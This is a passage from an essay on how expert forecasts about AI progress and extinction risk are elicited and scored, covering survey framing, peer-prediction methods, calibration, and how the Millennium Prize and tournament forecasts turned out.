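Besides changing the format, the follow-up gave people ten examples of probabilities to compare with, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The examples may have helped people express a belief that extinction is very unlikely, which is hard to do in whole percentages. But they may also have lowered the answers, since someone who thinks extinction is less likely than a baby becoming president will write a number above 10 million. A better experiment would use four groups to test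 each format with and without the examples.

I don't think the evidence shows that the lower figure is the real belief, even though people had better tools for expressing it. A person who says 5% in one survey and 1 in 15 million in another may feel only that extinction is possible but unlikely, and have no view about whether its probability is closer to that of a house fire or a lottery win. Either number would then be far more precise than the feeling.

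Paying for accuracy might not help. Under a $100 Brier payment, a person who believes 5% but reports 1 in 15 million loses only about 25 cents on average. Under the logarithmic score she would lose about $63, but she could respond to that incentive only if she knew which of the two numbers she believed.

The survey polled the public, so the effect may be smaller among experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought it probably affected the tournament's participants less. Grace and colleagues note that researchers who have thought more about AI risk tend to give higher numbers, so they are unlikely to switch to tiny ones after seeing a few examples. This is reasonable, but even if rewording changed experts' answers a thousand times less than the public's, it would still change them by a factor of several hundred.

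AI researchers show a milder inconsistency about extinction. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. It asked another 661 how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause such an outcome. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the median answer was 10% and the average was 19.4%. The 2022 survey found the same pattern in much smaller groups. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

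### What precise definitions leave out

When experts disagree because they understand a question differently, the obvious remedy is to write stricter resolution criteria. This is especially appealing for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) reports that the forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five ways to turn "human-level AGI" into a forecast question.

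Definitions of AGI can differ a great deal. Alexander describes two popular questions on Metaculus. The easier one requires a system to interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and pass the SAT, a college entrance exam. The harder one requires it to answer questions on any subject at an expert level, succeed in programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also require the system to explain its choices and to pass a Turing test by convincing judges that it is human. A machine could do all of this and still be worse than people at many jobs, so it could fall well short of AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence. Two experts who expect AGI in 2030 and 2050 may therefore expect exactly the same technological progress but define AGI differently.

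Precise criteria remove much of this confusion, but they also change what the question is about. Two experts are likely to understand LEAP's question about the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, in roughly the same way. But a minister who wants to know whether programmers will still have jobs would learn much less from the answer than from a good answer to a vaguer question about how well AI can do programmers' work. She also needs to know whether contest problems resemble the work at a software company, and who would check the AI's work there. Experts who agree about the benchmark may disagree about these other questions, and the survey won't show that disagreement.

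Sempere notes a similar difficulty with questions about the share of labour that machines have automated. New technology often replaces a service without doing the old job. Portable music players gave people music without automating concert halls, and a restaurant owner might likewise redesign the menu to suit machines instead of building a robot chef. Criteria that list existing tasks could miss such a change.

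One compromise is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers in an index, an approach Sempere credits to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. If an expert gives similar dates for five definitions of AGI, the exact wording matters less. If her dates are 30 years apart, we at least learn which abilities she considers hard. But answering near-identical questions is dull and takes more of the experts' time, and whoever builds the index has to decide how to weight the questions.

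Even careful rules need someone to apply them. In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit before July. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. Traders disputed the result, and the holders of a cryptocurrency token, who vote on such disputes, settled the market as "no". A trader could have been certain about what Zelensky wore and still have been willing to pay only 30 cents for a "yes" ticket, because its value depended on the vote. Whether a system counts as AGI is at least as open to dispute, so the price of an AGI ticket would partly measure what traders expect the judges to decide, much as Mayland's low forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem reflected the prize committee's timetable.

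### Comparing markets with polls

Bets and scored forecasts should also agree if both measure the same credences. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), the decision scientist Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to either a prediction market, which ranked traders by earnings, or a *prediction poll*, which collected probabilities and ranked people by Brier score. The participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons.

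Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll answers. Team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then made the result less cautious. Team polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions.

This is good evidence that scored polls can compete with markets as forecasting tools, but much weaker evidence about whether either measures belief. The polls benefited from an adjustment that moved their forecasts further from 50%. A common way to do this is to square the odds, which turns 70%, or 7 to 3, into about 84%, or 49 to 9. If everyone in a poll believes 70% and says so, the adjusted figure may be the better forecast even though nobody believes it.

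A later experiment, reported in 2019 by Jason Dana, Atanasov and two colleagues, came closer to testing validity. Traders had to state their probability for an event each time they traded on it. When similar methods were used to combine them, the stated probabilities were at least as accurate as the market prices. Using both was more accurate than using prices alone, so the traders' answers contained information that the prices did not reflect. This counts against the common assumption that bets reveal what people really think and survey answers don't.

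Agreement between a market and a poll rules out some explanations that apply to only one of them, such as a single rich trader moving the price, but not errors that they share. Traders and panelists read the same news and may misread the same criteria, and panelists can look up the price. The market and the poll can also agree on average while individuals give inconsistent answers, if the inconsistencies cancel out.

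For milestones far in the future, a ticket's price shouldn't match a panel's forecast, because traders pay less for a ticket that takes years to pay out. If a ticket pays $1 in 14 years, a trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere, and meant to hold the ticket to the end, should refuse to pay 60 cents for it even if she were certain that the milestone would arrive. A price of 60 cents therefore wouldn't confirm a panel's forecast of 60%.

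## Scoring forecasts that no outcome will settle in time

Distant dates weaken scored surveys too, even when the survey pays everyone on the same day. Under a $100 Brier payment, an expert who misreports her credence by ten points loses $1 on average. If the payment is due in 14 years, she discounts it at 4% a year, and she sees only a 50% chance that anyone will still be scoring the survey, that loss is equivalent to about 29 cents today. The score also can't show her whether she was overconfident, or help her improve, until the 14 years have passed.

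Some questions will never have a score. LEAP's first survey asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale that runs from a leading brand of windscreen wiper to the rise of humans. Murphy and colleagues call this question "inherently subjective" and don't plan to resolve it. The Forecasting Research Institute put it to the panel again in 2026. In the first survey, the institute offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful written reasons, but an expert could win one by arguing well for a number she doesn't believe.

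*Peer-based scoring* rewards a forecast by comparing it with other people's forecasts instead of with the outcome, so the organizers can pay within days. The danger is that forecasters may report what they expect others to say instead of what they believe. The economist John Maynard Keynes illustrated this problem in 1936 with an imagined newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick, so they stop choosing the faces they find prettiest.

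In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose asking forecasters for both their own answer to every distant question and a prediction of what other good forecasters will say. The organizers can score the prediction almost immediately. Karger and his coauthors caution that these scores are imperfect stand-ins for accuracy.

### Predicting another team's median

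Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe a method that works like this:

1. The organizers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
3. The smaller the squared distance between her prediction and that median, the more she earns.

If she expects the other team to research the question carefully and answer accurately, her best strategy is to do the same.

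But people can agree without doing any research. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If two of them will say zero, the third should too, and the same is true of the other two answers. Each answer is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own answer.

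Only the careful answer remains an equilibrium if we make some further assumptions:

- Anna always works hard, whatever the others do.
- Bob and Charlie know that someone like Anna is taking part.
- The prize is large enough to make the work worthwhile.
- Everyone expects careful forecasters to reach the same answer.

One diligent forecaster is enough here because everyone loses the prize if a single answer doesn't match. A median is much less sensitive to one person's answer. If eleven members of a twelve-person team say 100 million, the median is 100 million whatever Anna says, so the opposing team has to expect careful work from most of its rivals. The assumption that careful people will agree is also hard to accept for AI milestones, because LEAP's experts had time to think about the Millennium Prize question and still disagreed widely.

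### Two experiments with reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. Everyone earned $5. The researchers excluded people who rushed, failed checks or gave contradictory answers, which left 1,284 participants in three randomly assigned groups.

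| How participants could win one of five $100 prizes | Participants | Median error on central forecasts | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being closest to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Being closest to the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |

The errors are in standard deviations from the random-draw group's average, and lower is better. Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against the outcomes, and both did better than a random draw. Seventeen superforecasters did better still, at −0.87.

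The researchers also compared the groups on all five values that participants gave for each quantity, from the 5% point to the 95% point. The reciprocal group did slightly worse on this measure than the group scored on outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61). But the measure isn't a good test of honest uncertainty, because it adds up the squared distances between the five values and the outcome. A forecaster would therefore do best by giving her average estimate five times.

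This is good evidence that people will work for a peer-based prize. It is weaker evidence about what happens when experts predict one another, because the superforecasters on the target panel were competing for accuracy prizes. The questions also covered the next few weeks, and participants had links to past data for each one. An AI expert forecasting 2040 has no such data, and her colleagues' views are much harder to guess.

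The second experiment did have forecasters predict one another. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating American Covid deaths with and without each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. They earned more the closer they came to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, about 48,000 that year.

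Some later research fits the forecasters' ranking. For example, it found little benefit from banning large gatherings, which they had put near the bottom. Evidence for stay-at-home orders, the single policy they favoured most, turned out weaker, although the studies defined these orders in different ways.

We can't check what the policies would have done, but we can check the forecasts of total deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000. The typical forecaster gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the count had reached about 317,000 by late September. Both teams were reading the same epidemiological models and news, so they could easily agree with each other and still be wrong.

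### When an expert gains by hiding what she knows

Suppose an economist has good reasons to give a milestone a 60% chance, but expects the other team's median to be 20%. If she cares only about the prize, she should report 20%. In a model by Karger and colleagues, forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake, and the best report is a weighted average:

report = (a × her own best estimate + b × the average she expects from others) ÷ (a + b)

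Here, a is how much she cares about the truth, and b is the size of the prize. If b is three times a, she reports (60 + 3 × 20) ÷ 4, or 30%. Increasing the prize to make her work harder also moves her report further from her credence.

Under the model's assumptions, forecasters still report honestly because they start with no information in common. Each does her own research, and the result is her best estimate of both the truth and what the others will find on average.

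Once experts have all seen the same earlier forecast, reporting their true beliefs no longer gives them the best chance of winning the prize. Suppose last year's survey predicted that AI would assist with 20% of work hours by some date. An expert's own research points to 60%, and she trusts the two figures equally, so she believes 40%. She expects other experts' research to average 40% too. But they will also give half the weight to last year's figure, so she expects their beliefs to average 30% and should report 30% to match them. If they all reason the same way, she should expect their reports to average 25%, then 22.5%, and so on, until experts who cared only about the prize would all repeat last year's 20%.

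Karger and colleagues give two main replies. First, a forecaster who expects the others to be biased has less reason to copy the bias if they all have excellent records. Second, large teams that share information freely make it unlikely that only one side will know something important. Suppose a forecaster finds an untranslated article that would change people's minds, and each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%, so she should take the article into account.

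Rewarding forecasters for matching another team's median works for facts that anyone could look up. It works less well for an engineer who has seen confidential test results, because the other team may have no way to find them. It also doesn't help an expert whose colleagues have read the same papers and found them unconvincing. Even if she is right, she scores better by matching their median than by reporting what she believes.

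After the Covid tournament, 19 forecasters answered an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which they estimated differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. Seven forecasters said they had used their own team's median to guess the other team's, even where it might be inaccurate. Four had expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they might have information that it lacked. The differences were small, but these were hand-picked forecasters with no obvious stake in the answers.

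Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, illustrate the same problem by asking which American state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida. A geographer who is paid for agreeing with others may say Florida despite knowing that it is wrong.

Their remedy is to ask people for their own answer and the answers that less informed people would give, and to pay more for information that is harder to obtain. This method relies on experts knowing what non-experts believe, but not vice versa. The geographer who answers "Maine" can predict that others will say "Florida", but someone who guesses Florida is unlikely to predict that anyone will say "Maine".

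AI experts don't divide so neatly. Researchers who expect human-level AI by 2030 and those who doubt it can usually describe each other's views. To use the remedy on a single question, the organizers would have to know in advance which group was better informed, and if they knew that, they could just ask that group.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec, an economist and psychologist at MIT, published a different method in 2004 and called it the *Bayesian truth serum*. It asks each person to choose an answer from a list and to predict what share of respondents will choose each answer. The score has two parts:

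score = ln(x ÷ y) + α × the sum, over all the answers, of s × ln(t ÷ s)

In the first part, x is the share of people who chose the same answer as her, and y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. (To get the geometric mean of n predictions, we multiply them and take the nth root.) She earns points if her answer is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it. If 20% choose an answer and the geometric mean of the predictions was 10%, each person who chose it gets ln 2, or about 0.69, for this part.

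The second part scores her predictions. For each answer, s is its actual share and t is the share she predicted. The sum is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise. The organizers choose a positive number α to set how much the sum counts.

Suppose experts are asked whether a milestone is more likely than not to arrive by 2040. They start out thinking that their field is equally likely to be bullish, with 60% privately believing "yes", or sceptical, with 20% believing it. An expert's own opinion is evidence about which kind of field it is. Someone who believes "yes" gives a 75% chance that the field is bullish, since 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and so predicts that 50% of experts will say "yes". Someone who believes "no" gives a 33% chance that the field is bullish, and predicts that 33% of experts will say "yes".

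| | Bullish field | Sceptical field |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "yes" | 60% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of predictions for "yes" | 42.5% | 36.1% |
| First part of the score for saying "yes" | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| First part of the score for saying "no" | −0.34 | 0.24 |

An expert who believes "yes" expects about 0.11 points (0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59) for answering "yes" and −0.19 for answering "no". An expert who believes "no" expects 0.05 for answering "no" and −0.28 for answering "yes". Both expect a higher score if they answer honestly, even though nobody has checked whether the milestone arrives. The method works because people tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so they expect it to turn out more common than the average prediction.

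Prelec's proof assumes a very large number of respondents who all expect one another to be honest. It also assumes a *common prior*, which means that they would all predict the same distribution of answers if they ignored their own opinions. These assumptions can fail with AI experts. Suppose an expert believes "yes" but thinks only 5% of respondents agree, and she expects the average prediction of that share to be 15%. She then expects a higher score for a dishonest "no" (ln(95 ÷ 85), or 0.11) than for an honest "yes" (ln(5 ÷ 15), or −1.10).

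An expert's own opinion must also tell her something about other people's. If LEAP has just reported that 60% of the panel says "yes", and everyone predicts 60% again, "yes" and "no" both score ln 1, which is zero, so she has no reason to prefer the honest answer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI tools for economic theorists, describes a similar failure in *peer prediction*, a method that Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2005. When a person's own view tells her nothing about the answer used to score her, giving the same answer every time scores at least as well as answering honestly.

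Peer prediction turns each person's answer into a forecast of a randomly chosen colleague's answer, then scores that forecast. In the example above, "yes" becomes a forecast that the colleague has a 50% chance of saying "yes", and "no" becomes a forecast of 33%. Answering honestly is an equilibrium, but so is everyone saying "no" whatever they believe. With the logarithmic score, each expert would get ln(2/3), or −0.41, if everyone said "no". If everyone answered honestly, an expert who believed "yes" would expect to score −0.69 and one who believed "no" would expect −0.64, so they would all score higher by agreeing to say "no".

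Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Morgan Frank and others in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys. So the method can help even though participants are unlikely to work through the mathematics. They may believe researchers who tell them that honesty pays, as the students in Danz and colleagues' experiment mostly did until they saw the payoffs.

### Choice matching

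*Choice matching*, a later method published by Jakša Cvitanić, Prelec and two colleagues in 2019, is easier to explain. Each expert chooses an answer and predicts how many people will choose each one. Her score depends partly on the accuracy of her own predictions and partly on the accuracy of those made by others who chose the same answer. Her answer therefore determines which other people's predictions count towards her score.

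In the example with two fields, people who believe "yes" predict 50% and people who believe "no" predict 33%. An expert who believes "yes" expects a squared error of 0.030 from the first group and 0.058 from the second, so she should say "yes" to join the first group. An expert who believes "no" expects 0.036 from her own group and 0.063 from the other, so she should say "no".

This also requires a common prior. An expert who thinks the few people on her side exaggerate how many they are would rather be in the other group, and can join it by lying. Choice matching and the truth serum both ask people to choose from a list, so to learn a probability, the organizers would have to offer ranges such as 0–20% and 20–40%. They would then learn only which range the expert's credence falls in.

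### How many panelists will say "rapid"?

LEAP's question about how many panelists will call AI progress slow, moderate or rapid also depends on what other people think, but the institute will score it against a vote in December 2030. It plans to give voters a peer-based incentive to answer honestly. In their November 2025 paper, Murphy and colleagues list reciprocal scoring and choice matching as possible methods for the panel, and say the institute is still running experiments to decide what works best. Choice matching seems to suit a vote better, because reciprocal scoring would reward panelists for predicting the result.

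The institute first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a probability of rapid progress, and titotal shows how far apart the two could be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if it isn't. LEAP uses squared error for this question, which rewards reporting the average:

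0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36.1%

In a panel of 57, the size titotal imagines, about 51 people would choose "rapid" in the first case and 11 in the second, for an average of about 21, or 36%, when weighted by her probabilities. (The post's own figures of 49 and 13 don't match its percentages.) If the institute scored answers by their absolute distance from the result, her best answer would be 20%, since she thinks that figure has a 77% chance of being exactly right. With the same beliefs, she should therefore say 36% under one rule and 20% under the other, and she shouldn't say 23% under either.

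We can also work backwards from an answer to a credence:

credence = (answer − share if not rapid) ÷ (share if rapid − share if not rapid)

With titotal's shares of 90% and 20%, an answer of 23% implies a probability of about 4%. If the expert instead expects shares of 70% and 5%, the same answer implies about 28%. LEAP didn't ask for these shares, so we can't convert the published average into a probability.

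The Forecasting Research Institute's corrected wording is that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". This describes the question correctly, but some panelists probably answered a different one. The full text ran to more than three pages, mostly scenario descriptions, and didn't repeat the question itself at the end. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted to misreading it. A footnote in the original paper gave a third version, in which the question asked for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

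The institute reasonably defends asking about votes on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and without a vote there would be nothing to score. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the paper, gives the example of a stubborn panelist named Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his colleagues will say is more useful than asking for his own view, and the institute can reward him if he is right. Karger adds that several pieces of evidence support each of the paper's main findings, and titotal accepts this.

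But the defence shows that the question is useful for forecasting how the panel will vote, not for measuring experts' credences about AI progress. As titotal notes, an expert who forecasts 50% might trust the panel completely and think rapid progress has an even chance, or might expect the panelists to answer at random whatever happens.

titotal suggests asking for the expert's own probability as well, even though nobody can score it, and asking what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, with similar questions for the other scenarios. The institute could then compare the answers. If an expert gave 23%, 90% and 20% but also forecast that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", she would probably have written down her own credence again instead of predicting the vote.

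## What resolved forecasts can show about the elicited numbers

Once a milestone arrives or its deadline passes, anyone can score the forecasts. But the score combines how well informed the forecaster was, how closely her report matched her belief, and how lucky she was. Suppose the engineer thinks each of ten milestones has a 40% chance but reports 90% for each, and nine arrive. Her average Brier penalty is 0.09, and it would have been 0.34 if she had reported 40%. Now suppose an economist reports 90% for each of ten other milestones, and only four arrive. His average penalty is 0.49, higher than hers, even though he reported what he believed.

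Even a series of scores can't show whether the forecasts were honest, but a pattern of errors can still be informative. If lab employees overestimate their own company's progress but not their rivals', loyalty is probably affecting their answers. But the scores can't show whether loyalty has changed what they believe or only what they say.

### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 40% of all milestones arrive on time, someone who gives every milestone a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the likely ones from the unlikely ones. The ability to tell them apart is called *resolution*, which is unrelated to resolution criteria.

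The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how the Brier score combines the two. Sort the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. For each group, let f be that probability, h the share of its events that happened, and w the group's share of all the forecasts. If H is the share of all the events that happened, then

average Brier penalty = sum of w(f − h)² − sum of w(h − H)² + H(1 − H)

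The first sum measures miscalibration and the second measures resolution. The last term depends only on the events.

Suppose an expert gives 50 milestones an 80% chance and another 50 a 20% chance. If 35 of the first group and 5 of the second are reached, the overall rate is 40%. Her forecasts were ten points too high in both groups, which adds 0.01 to her average penalty. The groups' rates, 70% and 10%, are each 30 points from the overall rate, so her resolution is 0.09, which is subtracted from the penalty. Someone who said 40% every time would have an average penalty of 0.24. Hers is 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.16.

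The decomposition is the same whether the expert believed the forecasts she gave and was too optimistic, or believed 70% and 10%, which would have been perfectly calibrated, and added ten points to each to please her employer.

Showing that an expert is miscalibrated also takes many resolved forecasts. Suppose the events she calls 70% likely happen 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard significance test, a researcher needs about 170 independent events that the expert called 70% likely. At five or six questions a month, LEAP will ask about 200 questions in its first three years, and many have deadlines in 2030 or later.

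### Two proofs and an open question

LEAP asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. A yes requires credible reports of this by the Clay Mathematics Institute and, if humans found the solution, a panel's judgement that AI's help was substantial. Murphy and colleagues give the experts' forecasts for each deadline:

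| Deadline (end of year) | Lower quartile of experts | Median | Upper quartile | Top tenth gave at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

About a year after the experts answered, AI solved one of the problems and did much of the work on another. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge developed it with the company's model, Claude. The next day, specialists in Lean, a language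 for computer-checked proofs, certified it as correct, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

LEAP's question still hasn't formally resolved. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the Clay institute listed both problems as "Active" on 23 November, although in September it had described the Navier–Stokes problem as "apparently" settled. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said its rules date from a "pre-AI era" and that it hadn't decided what to do about the Riemann hypothesis prize (The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

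The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a two-year wait after a refereed journal or similar outlet publishes a solution. If the institute then thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people to report on it. The institute can relax the conditions for the outlet if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct, and it can change the rules. Unless it changes them, neither proof can complete the process by the end of 2027, because both appeared in 2026. To finish by the end of 2030, a proof would need to be in a suitable publication by the end of 2028.

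But LEAP requires only that the institute credibly report that someone has found a solution, not that a prize be awarded. If the institute dropped the word "apparently" next year, the Forecasting Research Institute could reasonably resolve all three questions as yes. The same two proofs could therefore lead to very different scores. The table below adds up the Brier penalties across the three deadlines for three forecasters: an expert who gave the median answers, the superforecaster Dan Mayland (2%, 40% and 80%), and someone who said 50% each time.

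| When Clay first reports a solution that counts | Median answers | Mayland | 50% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 1.61 | 1.36 | 0.75 |
| 2028 to 2030 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 2031 to 2040 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| After 2040 or never | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

In every row, AI has already done the mathematics. The penalty for the median answers could still be 0.21 or nearly eight times that, depending on how quickly a committee works and how the survey's organizers read the committee's statements. A delay of several years would not be unusual. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced the prize for it in 2010.

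Other forecasters answered differently worded questions. In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, isinlor (2020) asked Metaculus users who or what would solve the next problem, and in November 2025 they gave AI a 38% chance. Someone could have given AI 90% on that question while expecting the next solution to be decades away. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In mid-2026, the median date from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude's work, so the Riemann proof might not count there even after a journal publishes it.

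### What a single outcome shows

Suppose the institute reports a solution before 2040. An expert who said 81% gave this outcome 2.7 times as much probability as an expert who said 30%. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be the better guide should now favour the first by 2.7 to 1, or 73% to 27%. This is only modest evidence about whose judgement is better, and it doesn't show whether either expert was sincere.

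The experts' written reasons are more informative than their scores will be. Murphy and colleagues quote a mathematician who wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this sort of creative work "at all". The two proofs count heavily against that view. Others gave low figures for 2027 and 2030 because of the two-year wait, and they may turn out to be right. Two experts who gave the same number for these different reasons would get the same score, even though only one of them was wrong about AI.

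Luck also played a part among the bullish experts. Many relied on Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind might solve a problem within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it about 20 months after his remark. It is hard to say how much credit the people who trusted Hassabis deserve, since they were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but wrong about the company.

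### Accuracy in the existential risk tournament

A larger set of outcomes comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, in which 169 experts and superforecasters took part. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI on four questions.

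| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

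All four results depended largely on how fast language models improved. If the superforecasters made one mistake about that, the evidence is closer to a single ratio of between 2 and 4 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the tests were independent.

The experts may have been more accurate on AI because they were enthusiastic about their own technology, not because they knew more about it. Similar enthusiasm may have made experts less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

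Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change or another that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The algorithms have no beliefs, so accurate numbers don't have to be anyone's credences. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though the median need not match what any participant believed.

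The institute had hoped to learn whose views on long-term risks to trust, but found no significant link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about those risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. One reason is that people can agree on how quickly benchmark scores will rise but disagree about what high scores mean for the wider world.

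LEAP has few resolved forecasts so far. The median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, soon proved too low. That result doesn't count as hundreds of separate tests, even though the panel is large, because the experts had read much of the same news and could all have been surprised by the same advance.

### Rare events and related milestones

Outcomes are least informative when the probabilities are small. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If no catastrophe happens, the first forecaster gave that outcome 99% and the second gave it 90%, so it favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. Thirty independent non-events would favour the first by 1.1³⁰, or about 17 to 1. If the forecasts were 0.1% and 1%, it would take about 316 non-events to reach that ratio. A single catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by 10 to 1, cancelling out about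 24 of the non-events in the first example.

Independence is a strong assumption for AI events. Suppose the 30 events fall into three groups, and within each group either all the events happen or none do. Thirty non-events then provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, and they favour the 1% forecaster by about 1.3 to 1.

AI milestones can arrive together. About a month after the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI released more than 700 papers from its model, covering hundreds of mathematical problems (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). A forecaster who had given each of those problems a 1% chance would have looked wrong hundreds of times, but might have made only one mistake, about how capable the next model would be. Similarly, a 90% forecast for each problem would have looked impressive, but might have reflected only one correct judgment about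 that model's capability.

### Are extinction forecasts too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the lack of a track record central to a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Their argument starts from the idea that a government needs to justify costly restrictions with reasons that the people affected can assess. They consider three ways to justify a probability:

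- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier drivers, but there is no comparable set of cases for extinction caused by AI.
- **A theory.** Astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids, but nobody has an equally good model of how AI would develop and cause extinction.
- **Expert judgement.** Without data or a theory, a government has to trust the forecaster, and we can't measure anyone's skill at forecasting events this rare.

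Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ordinary scoring would barely reveal a habit of overestimating tiny risks. A forecaster who gives 1% to events whose real chance is one in a million has an expected Brier score only about 0.0001 worse than that of an honest, perfectly informed forecaster. Forecasters could therefore have excellent records and still be wrong about extinction by a factor of 10,000. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

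One reply is that governments have to judge the risk anyway. A minister who rejects a costly safety rule because the danger is speculative is treating the probability as low, and an explicit number would at least let others challenge that judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as making society more resilient. This is sensible where such policies exist, but someone still has to decide how wide the range is, and a range that includes 10% may justify much more expensive measures than one that stops at 0.1%.

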